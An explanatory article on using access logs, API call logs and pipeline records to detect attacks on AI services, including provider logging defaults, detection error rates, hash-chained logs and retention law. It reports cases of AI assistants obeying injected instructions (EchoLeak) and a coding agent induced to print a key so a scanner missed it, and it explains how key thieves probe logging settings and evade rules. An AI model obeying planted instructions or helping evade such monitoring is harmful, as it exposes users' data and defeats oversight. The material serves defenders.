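# Monitoring access logs, API call logs and data pipelines to detect attacks on AI systems

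## What the logs of an AI system record and which attacks leave traces in them

Companies that build or run AI models keep logs, which are files where their computers record dated entries for events such as a sign-in, a question to a model or the copying of a file. Security teams read these logs to detect attacks. Some attacks are ordinary computer crimes, such as stealing a password or copying a database. Others are specific to AI models. A rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it a great many questions and training a second model on the answers, and a saboteur can plant false material in the data from which a model learns. Log monitoring is a detection control, meaning that it detects attacks that are under way or already over. Someone still has to act on the findings to stop an attack.

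### One request and one training file

A hypothetical insurance company uses claims software that sends questions to a large language model, a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. An outside provider runs the model and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

Before the insurer sends any questions, an administrator signs in to the provider's website and creates an API key, a secret string that identifies the account and lets whoever holds it use the account. The access log records sign-ins, new keys and changes to permissions. OpenAI's *Audit Logs*, the reference page for the access log it offers API customers, lists 51 types of event, including failed logins, new role assignments and changes to rate limits (caps on how much an account may ask in a given time). If the administrator acts in a browser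 session, the entry includes a network address. If a program acts with an API key, the documented fields include a tracking ID for the key and the user or service account behind it, but no address. The log does not contain the text of questions and answers, according to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*.

When the claims software sends a request to summarise a claim and draft a letter, the provider's servers check the key, pass the text to the model, return the answer and add an entry to the API call log. These entries vary in detail. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out models through a service called Bedrock and offers two such logs. The first, CloudTrail, records who made the call, when, from which address, with what software and to which model, as shown in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. The second holds the full text of the question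 and the answer, but is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. The text log has no field for the network address and the CloudTrail entry for a model call has no text, so an investigator needs both to find out what somebody asked and from where.

The model may need more than the question to answer, so it looks up the wording of the policy in a document store. If the insurer has set it up as an agent, a model that acts through software tools, it also queries the customer database. Depending on the settings, every lookup and tool call can leave its own record. AWS classes reads and writes of stored files, document retrieval and calls to agents as "data events". CloudTrail does not log these by default because there are so many of them, and AWS charges extra for logging them. On default settings, the insurer would have a record of its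 ordinary calls to the model but no record of which files anyone read. *Defending AI Systems*, published by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), urges organisations to capture prompts, model activity, tool executions and changes to an agent's memory.

Network equipment can write flow records of this traffic, which list the two addresses, the time and the number of bytes. These records can show that 200 gigabytes left the network but not what the data was, and encryption usually hides the content of the traffic itself.

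Training a model leaves a different set of records. Suppose the insurer gathers its old letters to train its own model to write letters in the house style. The files pass through a data pipeline, the series of steps that collects, cleans, stores and delivers data. *Towards Secure MLOps*, a survey of attacks on such pipelines, describes the usual stages, from collection and cleaning through training and testing to approval and release.

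A collection job copies a file of letters into storage, and the storage log records the write and the account that made it. A cleaning job reads the file, removes duplicates and writes a new version, and the job history records the start time, the code that ran, and the input and output files. The training job reads the clean version and writes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An approval record names the person who let the model go live. These records are most useful when someone compares them. Jobs normally make the changes to files in a pipeline, so a write in the storage log with no matching job is worth investigating.

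### A single API call, field by field

The provider might record the following for one of the insurer's requests. The values are invented, and the fields vary by provider. A token is a chunk of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.

| Field | Value | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-11-03, 02:14:07 UTC | Activity at odd hours; requests spaced too evenly for a person |
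| Account | acct-4471 | Whose contract, bill and past behaviour the request belongs to |
| Key identifier | key-09c2 | Which of the account's keys made the call, and so which program or employee may have leaked it |
| Network address | 203.0.113.58 | Rough location and network operator; one key in two distant cities; many accounts behind one address |
| Model | large-3 | A move to a dearer model, or to one this account has never used |
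| Tokens in | 412 | Length of the question; hundreds of near-equal lengths suggest a template |
| Tokens out | 3,950 | Length of the answer, here some 3,000 words; long answers run up the bill on a stolen key and make good training material |
| Status code | 200 (success) | Runs of 401 (credentials refused) suggest someone trying out keys; runs of 429 (too many requests) suggest someone pushing at a limit |
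| Duration | 41.3 seconds | How long the provider's machines were busy; with the time of the next request, how long the caller paused before asking again |

Nothing in this record is suspicious by itself, since many firms run their claims in a batch at night. The same record would look suspicious if key-09c2 had made every earlier call from one office in Leeds, or if forty refused attempts from the same address had come just before it.

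Some fields are also more trustworthy than others. The provider's systems fill in the time, the account and the token counts, but the caller supplies others. In AWS's text log, for example, the caller can attach tags such as a team name, so a thief can tag requests "production" just as an employee would. The network address is real, but it may belong to a relay that the attacker rents.

When a model streams its answer piece by piece, CloudTrail writes one event for the call and a second, with the token counts, after the answer ends. The two events look almost alike, and AWS warns that counting both overstates the volume of calls. A monitoring team that does so could mistake a customer's switch to streamed answers for a doubling of traffic.

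### Four kinds of attack and where they show

ATLAS is the best-known catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE (2023), the US non-profit research organisation that maintains it, describes it as a living knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, based on real attacks and realistic demonstrations. For log monitoring, it helps to sort the attacks into four groups by where they leave traces.

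**Unauthorised access** means using somebody else's account or key. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes a case involving a group called Storm-2139. Its members collected customers' publicly exposed credentials, used them to get into accounts on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and ran tools that other people used to make non-consensual sexual images of celebrities.

**Theft of weights or data** means copying the files themselves. The thief may be an outsider with stolen credentials or an employee with valid ones. Both must read the files and move them, which leaves traces in the storage log and the flow records.

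**Automated abuse** covers programs that send requests in bulk for a purpose the provider forbids. The most important case is model extraction, which means building a copy of a model, or of one of its abilities, from its answers. *Model Extraction*, from the US research institute RAND, describes how an attacker collects thousands of question-and-answer pairs and trains a copy on them at a fraction of the original cost. RAND rates the difficulty as low to moderate, and calls the attack relatively easy where the owner has no access controls or query limits. This kind of training is called distillation. Companies routinely use it on their own models, but it becomes illicit when someone does it covertly against the owner's terms.

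MITRE also treats extraction as a form of theft. Its *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* category groups extraction with attacks that draw private training data out of a model's answers. For log monitoring, though, how extraction differs from stealing a weights file matters more than what they share. Extraction moves no weights file, so the evidence is in the API call log and not in the storage log.

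**Tampering with training or inference data** changes what the model learns or what it reads when it answers requests (inference). CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who adds fake reviews to a dataset so that the model will favour certain products. An attacker can also plant instructions in a document that the model will read during inference, which is called indirect prompt injection.

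| Attack | Main record | Further traces |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Access log: sign-ins, new keys, changed permissions | API call log: new address, new model, sudden volume |
| Theft of weights or data | Storage log: reads of large or rarely used files | Flow records: large transfers out; access log: new permissions shortly before |
| Automated abuse, including model extraction | API call log: volume, timing, similar requests | Access log: many new accounts or keys |
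| Tampering with training or inference data | Storage writes and pipeline job histories | Records of retrieved documents and agents' tool calls |

ATLAS also numbers its countermeasures, and the one for logging is AML.M0024, "AI Telemetry Logging". Telemetry is the data a running system sends out about its own operation. MITRE added the countermeasure in March 2025 and last revised it in June 2026. It advises operators to log the inputs and outputs of their deployed models. For agents, operators should also log the intermediate steps of actions and decisions, the data the agents access, the tools they use, the installation commands they run and the identity of each agent. The aim is to detect threats and limit harm, and MITRE notes that logging can also deter attackers who want to remain unnoticed.

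MITRE links AML.M0024 to the techniques it should help against, including model extraction, leaks of training data through answers, prompt injection and misuse of an agent's tools. The list omits training data poisoning, which makes sense because logging a deployed model's inputs and outputs starts only after training ends. For poisoning, MITRE lists other measures, chiefly AML.M0025, which involves keeping a record of each dataset's source and every modification to it. AML.M0014 adds a check on files by cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. An operator who implemented only AML.M0024, exactly as written, would cover the third row of the table well but leave large gaps in the second and fourth.

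### Detection, rules and error rates

Most security measures try to prevent attacks. CoSAI's preventive measures include encrypting saved weights and giving each API user only the permissions the job requires. Monitoring is a form of detection, but in practice prevention and detection depend on each other. For example, MITRE recommends capping requests per account as a preventive measure (AML.M0004). In the same entry, it advises operators to monitor for people who get around the cap by spreading requests out, rotating accounts or using stolen credentials. MITRE also notes that limits may do nothing against an attack that needs few requests.

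Detectors come in two broad types. The first, a fixed rule, compares a record with a condition written in advance. For example, a rule might raise an alert if anyone changes the storage location of the training data, or if an account sends more than 1,000 requests in a day. Rules are easy to run and explain, but an attacker who knows a rule can evade it. In one ATLAS case, researchers got Anthropic's coding agent to print an API key without its standard prefix, so GitHub's secret scanner did not recognise it as a key. The researchers then recovered the full key by adding the prefix back.

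A learned baseline describes normal activity from past records, and the detector compares new activity with it. Suppose an account has sent 200 requests a day on average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 40. One day it sends 400. The distance from normal is

(400 − 200) / 40 = 5 standard deviations,

which is far outside the account's usual range. The rule with its limit of 1,000 would have missed it, and would meanwhile have raised an alert every single day for a large customer whose normal volume is 50,000. But a baseline has troubles of its own. A new account has no past. If a thief was already at work while the detector was learning, the theft is part of "normal". And a patient attacker can raise the volume a little each week.

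Real products mix the two approaches. AWS's threat detection service, GuardDuty, looks for events such as a user who signs in from a new location and then removes a model's safety filters or changes where its training data comes from. Recognizing a new location requires a history of the user's sign-ins, but a plain rule could detect the other actions.

Three numbers measure how well a detector works. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that raise an alert. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. For example, a provider might have 1,000 accounts, of which 10 are hostile in a given week, and a detector that flags 8 of the hostile accounts and 20 of the 990 harmless ones.

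- True positive rate: 8 / 10 = 80%
- False positive rate: 20 / 990 ≈ 2%
- Precision: 8 / (8 + 20) ≈ 29%

With a false positive rate of 2%, about seven alerts in ten in the example are false alarms, and the proportion rises as attacks get rarer. The number of false alarms also depends on the unit used for the rate, which in the example is one account in one week. If each harmless account sends 1,000 requests and the detector wrongly flags 2% of those *requests*, the analysts face 19,800 false alarms that week instead of 20. A buyer therefore needs to know the unit to interpret a vendor's false positive rate.

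### Why a hostile request can look harmless

Attacks on ordinary websites are often visible in the text of the request. An attacker might type a database command into a search box or ask for a file that no visitor should know about, and a filter can match the odd text and block the request. Some attacks on models can be detected in the same way. AWS suggests searching the text log for keywords and structures that hint at prompt injection.

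A request log does not reveal an attack when the user's request is innocent. In a case that ATLAS records as EchoLeak, researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could steal private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by sending the victim a single email. The victim did not need to open the email or click on anything. Copilot retrieved it as background for an answer, followed the instructions inside and put the data where the attacker could collect it. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that criminals used it. In such an attack, the request log would show an employee asking an ordinary question, and the hostile text would be in the record of what the assistant retrieved, if anyone kept one.

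The account fields are not always useful either. In June 2026 MITRE added a technique in which malicious software on a victim's computer opens the public web page of an AI assistant and uses it to relay messages to and from the attacker. If the assistant works without a login, defenders have no key to revoke and no account history to compare with. They must rely on the text of the prompts, the web addresses that the assistant fetches and signs that a program is driving the browser.

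Extraction is the hardest attack to detect in logs because the attacker wants good answers, just as an honest customer does. The requests are well formed and paid for. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives the approximate wording of a prompt that the company saw repeatedly in copying operations, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights grounded in data. Thousands of legitimate users write similar prompts, and Anthropic grants that this one may seem benign on its own, but the pattern across many requests distinguishes an attack.

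The pattern need not show in any one account either. ATLAS reports that the operations Anthropic attributed to three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) sent about 16 million queries from about 24,000 accounts. The average was some 670 queries per account, which even a small hobby project could send in an afternoon. One of the proxy networks involved, a service that relays access through accounts it controls, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated requests from other customers. Single requests therefore give a detector almost no evidence of the copying. The detector has to analyse a traffic window, a batch of requests taken together, and choosing which requests belong in the batch is a large part of the problem.

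## Making sure the record exists, is intact and may lawfully be kept

A detector can analyze a window of traffic only if the requests in it were logged. Cloud services log some kinds of requests automatically and others only after the customer turns logging on for them. A small change in the customer's software can move its traffic into the second group.

### Which records are on by default

A cloud service can record changes to its settings, calls that programs make to a model, and the text sent and returned in those calls. AWS, Google and Microsoft all record settings changes by default, but they differ on the other two.

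On AWS, whether model calls are logged by default depends on the web address the customer's software sends them to. Bedrock has two, `bedrock-runtime` and `bedrock-mantle`. CloudTrail records model calls to the first automatically and at no charge. Calls to the second count as data events, so CloudTrail omits them by default, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. If the insurer's developers move the claims software from the first address to the second, CloudTrail stops recording its calls. Any text log the insurer had switched on stops too, because AWS does not capture `bedrock-mantle` calls in that log. Alerts that search for the old service name no longer fire. If the insurer then switches on data events, CloudTrail records the time, account and address of each call, but not the text. CloudTrail also omits requests through AWS's gateway for agents until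 the customer asks for them, as AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail Data Event Logging for Gateway* explains.

Customers who rent models through Google's Agent Platform cannot disable its Admin Activity log, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*. Model calls go into a separate Data Access log. Customers who want a record of requests to generate text need to turn on the relevant part of that log, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*. Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, also leaves Data Access logs off by default for its AI service. Google Cloud can save the text of sampled requests and answers to a database table. A sample is enough to study how staff use a model, but it is weak evidence in an investigation. If the customer saves one request in ten, the table has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of holding at least one of five hostile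 requests.

Microsoft automatically collects request counts and response times for the models in its Foundry service. It also generates an entry for every request, but nobody can save or search those entries until an administrator creates a "diagnostic setting" that sends them somewhere. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* describes the same default for Azure OpenAI. Even with this setting, Azure OpenAI does not log the text of prompts and responses, and it masks the last part of the caller's network address, according to Microsoft's *Implement advanced monitoring for Azure OpenAI through a gateway*. An investigator therefore couldn't distinguish a request from 203.0.113.58 from one sent by any of the 255 other addresses that share its first three parts.

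Microsoft's remedy is a gateway, a server between the company's programs and the model that receives every request in full. The gateway can also be set to log the text, up to 2 MB per message according to Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for language model APIs*. It delays each answer and is one more machine that can fail. When the monitoring fails, the company must either stop the application or let it run unrecorded, and it is better to decide which beforehand.

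| Service | Changes to settings | Each model call | Text of prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, `bedrock-runtime` | On | On | Off until enabled |
| AWS, `bedrock-mantle` | On | Off until enabled | Absent from AWS's text log |
| Google Agent Platform | On, cannot be disabled | Off until enabled | Off; samples once configured |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | On | Not saved until configured | Needs a gateway |

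### Making alterations show

An intruder who reaches the log can delete the entries that show the break-in. The usual defence is to send each entry promptly to append-only storage, which accepts new records but refuses edits and deletions for a fixed period. This storage should belong to a separate account with its own administrators, because an intruder with full control of the main account could otherwise change the storage rules. AWS delivers its text log only to storage in the same account and region, so the customer has to set up a second job to copy the entries out, and each entry stays exposed until that job runs.

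With append-only storage, everyone has to trust whoever operates it. Hash chaining lets an auditor check for changes without that trust. Let H be a cryptographic hash function and let || mean "joined to". The log begins with an agreed value h(0), and each new record gets the hash

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || record i).

Each hash depends on its own record and, through the previous hash, on every record before it.

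In this example, a log records how many files one account read in each of three hours: 12, 900 and 15. To keep the arithmetic short, the hash function H gives the remainder after division by 97, and the starting value h(0) is 50. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, whose output is 64 characters long. Joining 50 and 12 gives 5012, which leaves a remainder of 65, the value of h(1). The thief who read the 900 files then changes that record to 9.

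| Record | Original calculation | Calculation after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 \|\| 12 = 5012, hash 65 | 50 \|\| 12 = 5012, hash 65 |
| 2 | 65 \|\| 900 = 65900, hash 37 | 65 \|\| 9 = 659, hash 77 |
| 3 | 37 \|\| 15 = 3715, hash 29 | 77 \|\| 15 = 7715, hash 52 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 77 for record 2, where the log has 37. If the thief replaces the 37 with 77, the mismatch moves to record 3, where the auditor gets 52 and the log has 29. The thief can make the chain consistent again by rewriting every hash to the end, so the log's owner should regularly copy the latest hash to a place the thief cannot reach. The auditor can then compare the outside copy, 29, with the last hash in the rewritten log, 52, and see that something has changed.

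With the toy function, about one alteration in 97 would go undetected by chance. With SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to find a different record with the same hash. CloudTrail offers a version of this scheme. Every hour, AWS writes and signs a file containing the hashes of the new log files and of the previous hourly file.

A hash chain protects only the records that enter it. The insurer's calls to `bedrock-mantle` never produced a record, so the chain would pass every check without them. An intruder who controls the logging program can forge the log from the start, and the hashes will match the forged records. Deleting the most recent records also leaves a valid chain, but a copy of the last hash kept elsewhere would reveal the deletion.

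### Gaps and changed settings as signals

Turning off a log is itself an event, and it usually goes into a different log. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* describes a rule that raises an alert when anyone deletes or overwrites the settings for Bedrock's text log. Overwriting matters as much as deleting, because an intruder can redirect the text to storage that the defenders do not watch, and the log will still look switched on. All the detectors that read the text then go blind after a single command. (Intruders also tend to look up the logging settings before they act, which the access log can reveal.)

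Permiso Security, an identity security company, investigated the removal of audit logging across an entire Google Cloud organisation. The removal left a log entry recording the action, the services affected and the types of log removed. Engineers also change these settings for good reasons, such as cutting costs, so the team should compare an alert about such an entry with its list of planned changes.

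Records can also go missing with no change of settings. If CloudTrail has 10,000 calls for a day (after removing the duplicate events for streamed answers) and the text log has 9,400, then 600 need an explanation. Where there is only one log, the team can work out how unlikely a silence is. Suppose requests arrive independently at an average of λ = 6 an hour. The probability of an hour with none is

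P(0) = e^(−λ) = e^(−6) ≈ 0.25%,

which would happen by chance about once in 17 days. A three-hour silence has a probability of e^(−18), or about 1 in 66 million. Real traffic is less regular than this and drops at night, so the team needs an average for each hour of the week. It must also allow for entries that arrive late, a delay that Microsoft describes as inherent in its monitoring service. For a quiet system, a scheduled harmless request every ten minutes is more dependable. If its entry fails to appear, something between the model and the log has broken, whether or not an attacker broke it.

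### Logs as a target

A complete log of prompts and answers is worth stealing. In January 2025 researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of log entries, including users' chat histories, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. The keys were arguably the worst part, since a thief could have used them to get into other systems. Wiz reported that anyone who found the database could have taken full control of it, and so could have altered the records as well as read them. DeepSeek closed off access after Wiz got in touch.

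Some companies also buy text of this kind. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes resellers of model access that saved their users' conversations and sold them to AI companies as training material, generally without the users' knowledge.

Keeping less sensitive text reduces the damage. Software can redact prompts before storage, replacing names, card numbers and keys with placeholders. But it is easy to miss a field. For example, CloudTrail records tags on `bedrock-mantle` calls word for word, and AWS warns customers not to put secrets in tags.

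Redaction also removes evidence. If every customer number becomes "[NUMBER]", an analyst can no longer see that forty accounts asked about the same customer. As a compromise, the software can replace each number with a keyed hash, which is a tag calculated from the number and a secret key. The same number always gets the same tag, but the analyst cannot read the number. An ordinary hash, which uses no key, would not be enough because a thief could hash every possible phone number and look up the matches.

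Deleting a record from a hash chain breaks the chain. One solution is to chain a hash of each text and store the text elsewhere. The owner can then delete the text on schedule, and an auditor can still verify the order and number of the records. The software should add a random value to each text before hashing it and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise somebody could guess a short prompt and confirm the guess from the hash.

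### Detection against privacy

Many business customers want the provider to keep no text. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, the provider does not store prompts or answers after returning the answer, but there are exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep a flagged session for up to two years, and Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that score each exchange for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that OpenAI keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. ZDR promises cover only text, so they do not stop the provider from keeping a record that a call took place.

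On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models and began keeping their prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. A classifier that checks one variation at a time may pass each of them, although the whole batch is plainly an attack. Staff cannot read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in cases such as an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter.

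Customers objected, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026), which reports what the company heard from more than 100 of them. A firm that lets another supplier hold its data must notify its own clients and change their contracts. Some of the material is legally privileged or concerns drug safety, and rules limit who may see it, so an Anthropic reviewer might not be allowed to look at even a genuine alert. The DeepSeek database also supports their objection, since text that a provider never stored cannot leak from its logs.

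In the same announcement, Anthropic justifies retention by arguing that serious misuse can run across many sessions and accounts, and that stolen credentials are hard to detect without watching traffic over time. Cases in its misuse report, published the same month, support this. One operation ran fake profiles on dating apps and sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud or how it made money. In another case, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks. Records kept for 30 days would cover that whole episode, but records kept for 7 days would cover at most a third of it.

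These cases are a good argument for keeping some records, but a weaker one for keeping all the text for 30 days. Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for how many attacks a shorter period would miss. Anthropic also uses metadata about calls and accounts to find accounts that belong to proxy networks, which a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract need not prevent. Customers have to apply for ZDR, so somebody who opens hundreds of accounts with stolen cards is unlikely to have it. The harder case is a thief who uses a key stolen from a legitimate company with ZDR.

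Both companies have since looked for ways to analyse text that they do not hold. Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the text in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys if the customer chooses. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic and send any alerts to the customer, whose staff review them. In Anthropic's announcement, Wells Fargo says it helped to shape the design because its industry needs it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* attributes this statement to the bank's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma. The window of stored text still exists but has moved to the customer's side, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is only partly right to call the change a reversal. For organisations outside the scheme, Anthropic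 still requires 30-day retention on covered models unless it makes an exception.

OpenAI previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. It too can leave the text on the customer's infrastructure, but it shares alerts differently. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can act on that information, which matters when the customer is the offender and may ignore the alert.

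The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could test its privacy claims before the company published its planned white paper. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes a partial solution called remote attestation, where a computer proves to an outsider which software it is running. Tetali lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because each new version of the software needs a new proof.

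Another approach is to keep the text but show analysts only summaries. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for this. A model notes the topic of each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system turns each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and groups notes that are close together. A model then writes a title and summary for each group, and the system drops groups that contain too few accounts. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right topic 94% of the time.

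Clio also found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. But it needs stored conversations, and Anthropic left out customers with zero-retention agreements. The minimum group size, which protects individuals, would also hide a lone attacker with an unusual request.

### Legal duties and standards

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring and pricing life or health insurance. A model that set health premiums would be high-risk, but the hypothetical insurer's letter-writing software probably would not. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor how the system operates. Article 19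 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period.

Keeping logs for six months does not have to mean keeping prompts for six months, because Article 12 generally does not specify what each entry must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The main provision on detecting attacks is Article 15, which calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to threats such as poisoned training data.

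The 2024 text of the Act applies these duties from August 2, 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. A company therefore has to check the latest version of the Act for the date that applies to it.

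The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. It recognises network security as a legitimate interest for processing such data, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. A security team that keeps prompts for 30 days should be able to explain why 7 days would not be enough.

Technical standards give more detail about what to log, although they are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. In 2025 ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI as TS 104 223. The standard requires operators who claim to comply with it to log system and user actions ("shall"), but only recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches ("should").

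*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, advises operators to log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and to set up automated alerts. SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST, includes storing audit records on a physically separate system, protecting them cryptographically and alerting staff when logging fails. In 2025, NIST began adapting these controls for AI systems.

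## Stolen keys and unauthorised use in access logs

Criminals steal keys to AI models so that somebody else pays for running them. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) gave the practice its name. Researchers at Sysdig, a cloud security company, had watched attackers break into a server through a known flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. The attackers copied cloud credentials from the server and tried them on hosted language models.

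Brucato also worked out what such a theft could cost. Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time, cost $0.008 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.024 per 1,000 tokens of output, or $0.016 on average. AWS allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in each region (a group of data centres in one part of the world), and the calculation assumes four regions:

(500,000 / 1,000) × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day.

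This worst case assumes that the thief hits the limit in all four regions every minute of the day. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the worst case to more than $100,000 a day for newer models such as Claude 3 Opus. The traffic Sysdig measured was much more uneven. Of some 85,000 requests over several months, 61,000 came within three hours on July 11, 2024, or between five and six a second. A team that checked its spending once a day could have failed to notice the burst until it was over.

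### How thieves get keys and sell access

Many keys leak through carelessness, such as when a developer leaves one in published code, and thieves search for these leaks on a large scale. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned their code for secrets. A separate group advertised cheap access to Claude, sent its customers' questions to a different model, and installed software that stole the customers' real Anthropic credentials. In a similar scheme, the malware stayed on the victim's computer and collected new credentials after the victim reset the old ones. Revoking a key is therefore not enough if the machine that holds the replacement is infected.

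To sell access, a thief can put the stolen keys behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives each buyer's request, attaches one of the keys and forwards the request to the provider. The buyers never see a key, so they cannot run off with it. In the victim's log, many strangers appear as one customer. About 95% of the prompts Sysdig examined were role-play, much of it sexual, and one came from a student at a Russian university who wanted help with a degree project. (Stolen keys also supply some of the operations that copy models.)

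If the insurer had switched on its text log, it would be easy to spot someone suddenly using the claims key for role-play with fictional characters. Thieves know this, and the makers of OAI Reverse Proxy, a popular proxy program, say it will not use any AWS key with text logging enabled. Turning on the log may therefore deter some buyers of stolen keys as well as record what they do.

### A theft in the order of its log entries

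Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, reconstructed a more recent theft, on November 28, 2025. The victim had left working AWS credentials in publicly readable storage, among documents meant for an AI model to look up. The intruder gained administrator access eight minutes after stealing the credentials. Some of the intruder's commands referred to account numbers and a code repository that did not exist, which suggests that a language model was writing the commands.

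The following table combines the events from this case with those from Sysdig's 2024 reports, using CloudTrail's event names. The order of events varies from one thief to the next.

| Stage | Event in CloudTrail | What the thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| The key appears on a new network | Any event; compare `sourceIPAddress` with the key's history | A first foothold |
| Tests permissions | `InvokeModel`, ending in `ValidationException` or `AccessDenied` | Knowledge of whether the key can run models |
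| Lists models | `ListFoundationModels`, `ListCustomModels` | A menu of what the account offers |
| Asks whether the text is logged | `GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` | Knowledge of whether anyone can read the prompts |
| Enables more models | `PutFoundationModelEntitlement`, `AcceptAgreementRequest` | Access to models the victim never asked for |
| Sends sustained traffic | `InvokeModel`, `Converse` | Answers to use or sell |

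In the 2024 case, the attackers tested whether the key had permission to use a model by requesting an answer with a maximum length of minus one token, which is impossible. If the key had lacked permission, AWS would have returned `AccessDenied`. It returned `ValidationException` because the length was invalid, so the attackers learned, without running the model, that the key worked.

Brucato published a rule that raises an alert on any `InvokeModel` call with that error. A developer who mistypes a setting will also trigger it. The log records the error message, which identifies the setting that was out of range, so it would be sensible to narrow the rule to impossible answer lengths.

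In the 2025 case, the intruder looked up the text log's settings, found the log switched off, and then called nine models from five makers. Most business software needs only one or two models, and Brucato and Clark treat calls to a model that nobody in the account uses as a warning sign. In 2024, Sysdig saw some other thieves delete the text log's settings, but CloudTrail still recorded each call.

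A rule can also detect several of these events in a row. *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026), from the log-search software company Elastic, describes a rule that fires when someone uses a long-term key to list the available models and then calls a model with it within 15 minutes. A long-term key works until somebody revokes it. Most legitimate software on Bedrock uses temporary credentials instead, so this combination is unusual in normal operation.

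A thief can evade this rule by waiting 16 minutes or by obtaining temporary credentials. The 2025 intruder used five user accounts and 14 temporary sessions, for a total of 19 identities. If one identity lists the models and another calls them, a rule that tracks each key separately detects only half of the pattern. Grouping requests by network address would not have helped either, because the intruder's tool changed the address with every request. Monitoring the creation of new credentials is a better approach. The intruder had to create a new access key to take over each of four existing users, and a rule can detect each of those events.

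Rules also go out of date. In 2024 AWS introduced a second way to call models, `Converse`, and Sysdig saw attackers using it within 30 days. CloudTrail does not log these calls as `InvokeModel`, so a rule that searches only for the older name misses them.

### Signals and their innocent explanations

Most signs of a stolen key also appear in legitimate use. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest. This ranking is a judgement, because the published cases don't include error rates for individual signs.

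| Signal | Innocent explanation | When to take it more seriously |
|---|---|---|
| Client software not seen before | A routine upgrade | The operating system changes too |
| New country or network | Travel, a VPN, a move to another data centre | The key belongs to a server with a fixed address |
| Calls in a new region | Expansion abroad; automatic routing by AWS | Several new regions within minutes |
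| Jump in spending | A product launch, a yearly batch job, a program stuck in a loop | It follows other signals on the same key |
| Burst of permission errors | Somebody tightened the permissions of a working program | The errors cover many different actions |
| Text-log check, then calls to unused models | A security audit that overlaps with a trial of new models | Nobody in the company admits to either |

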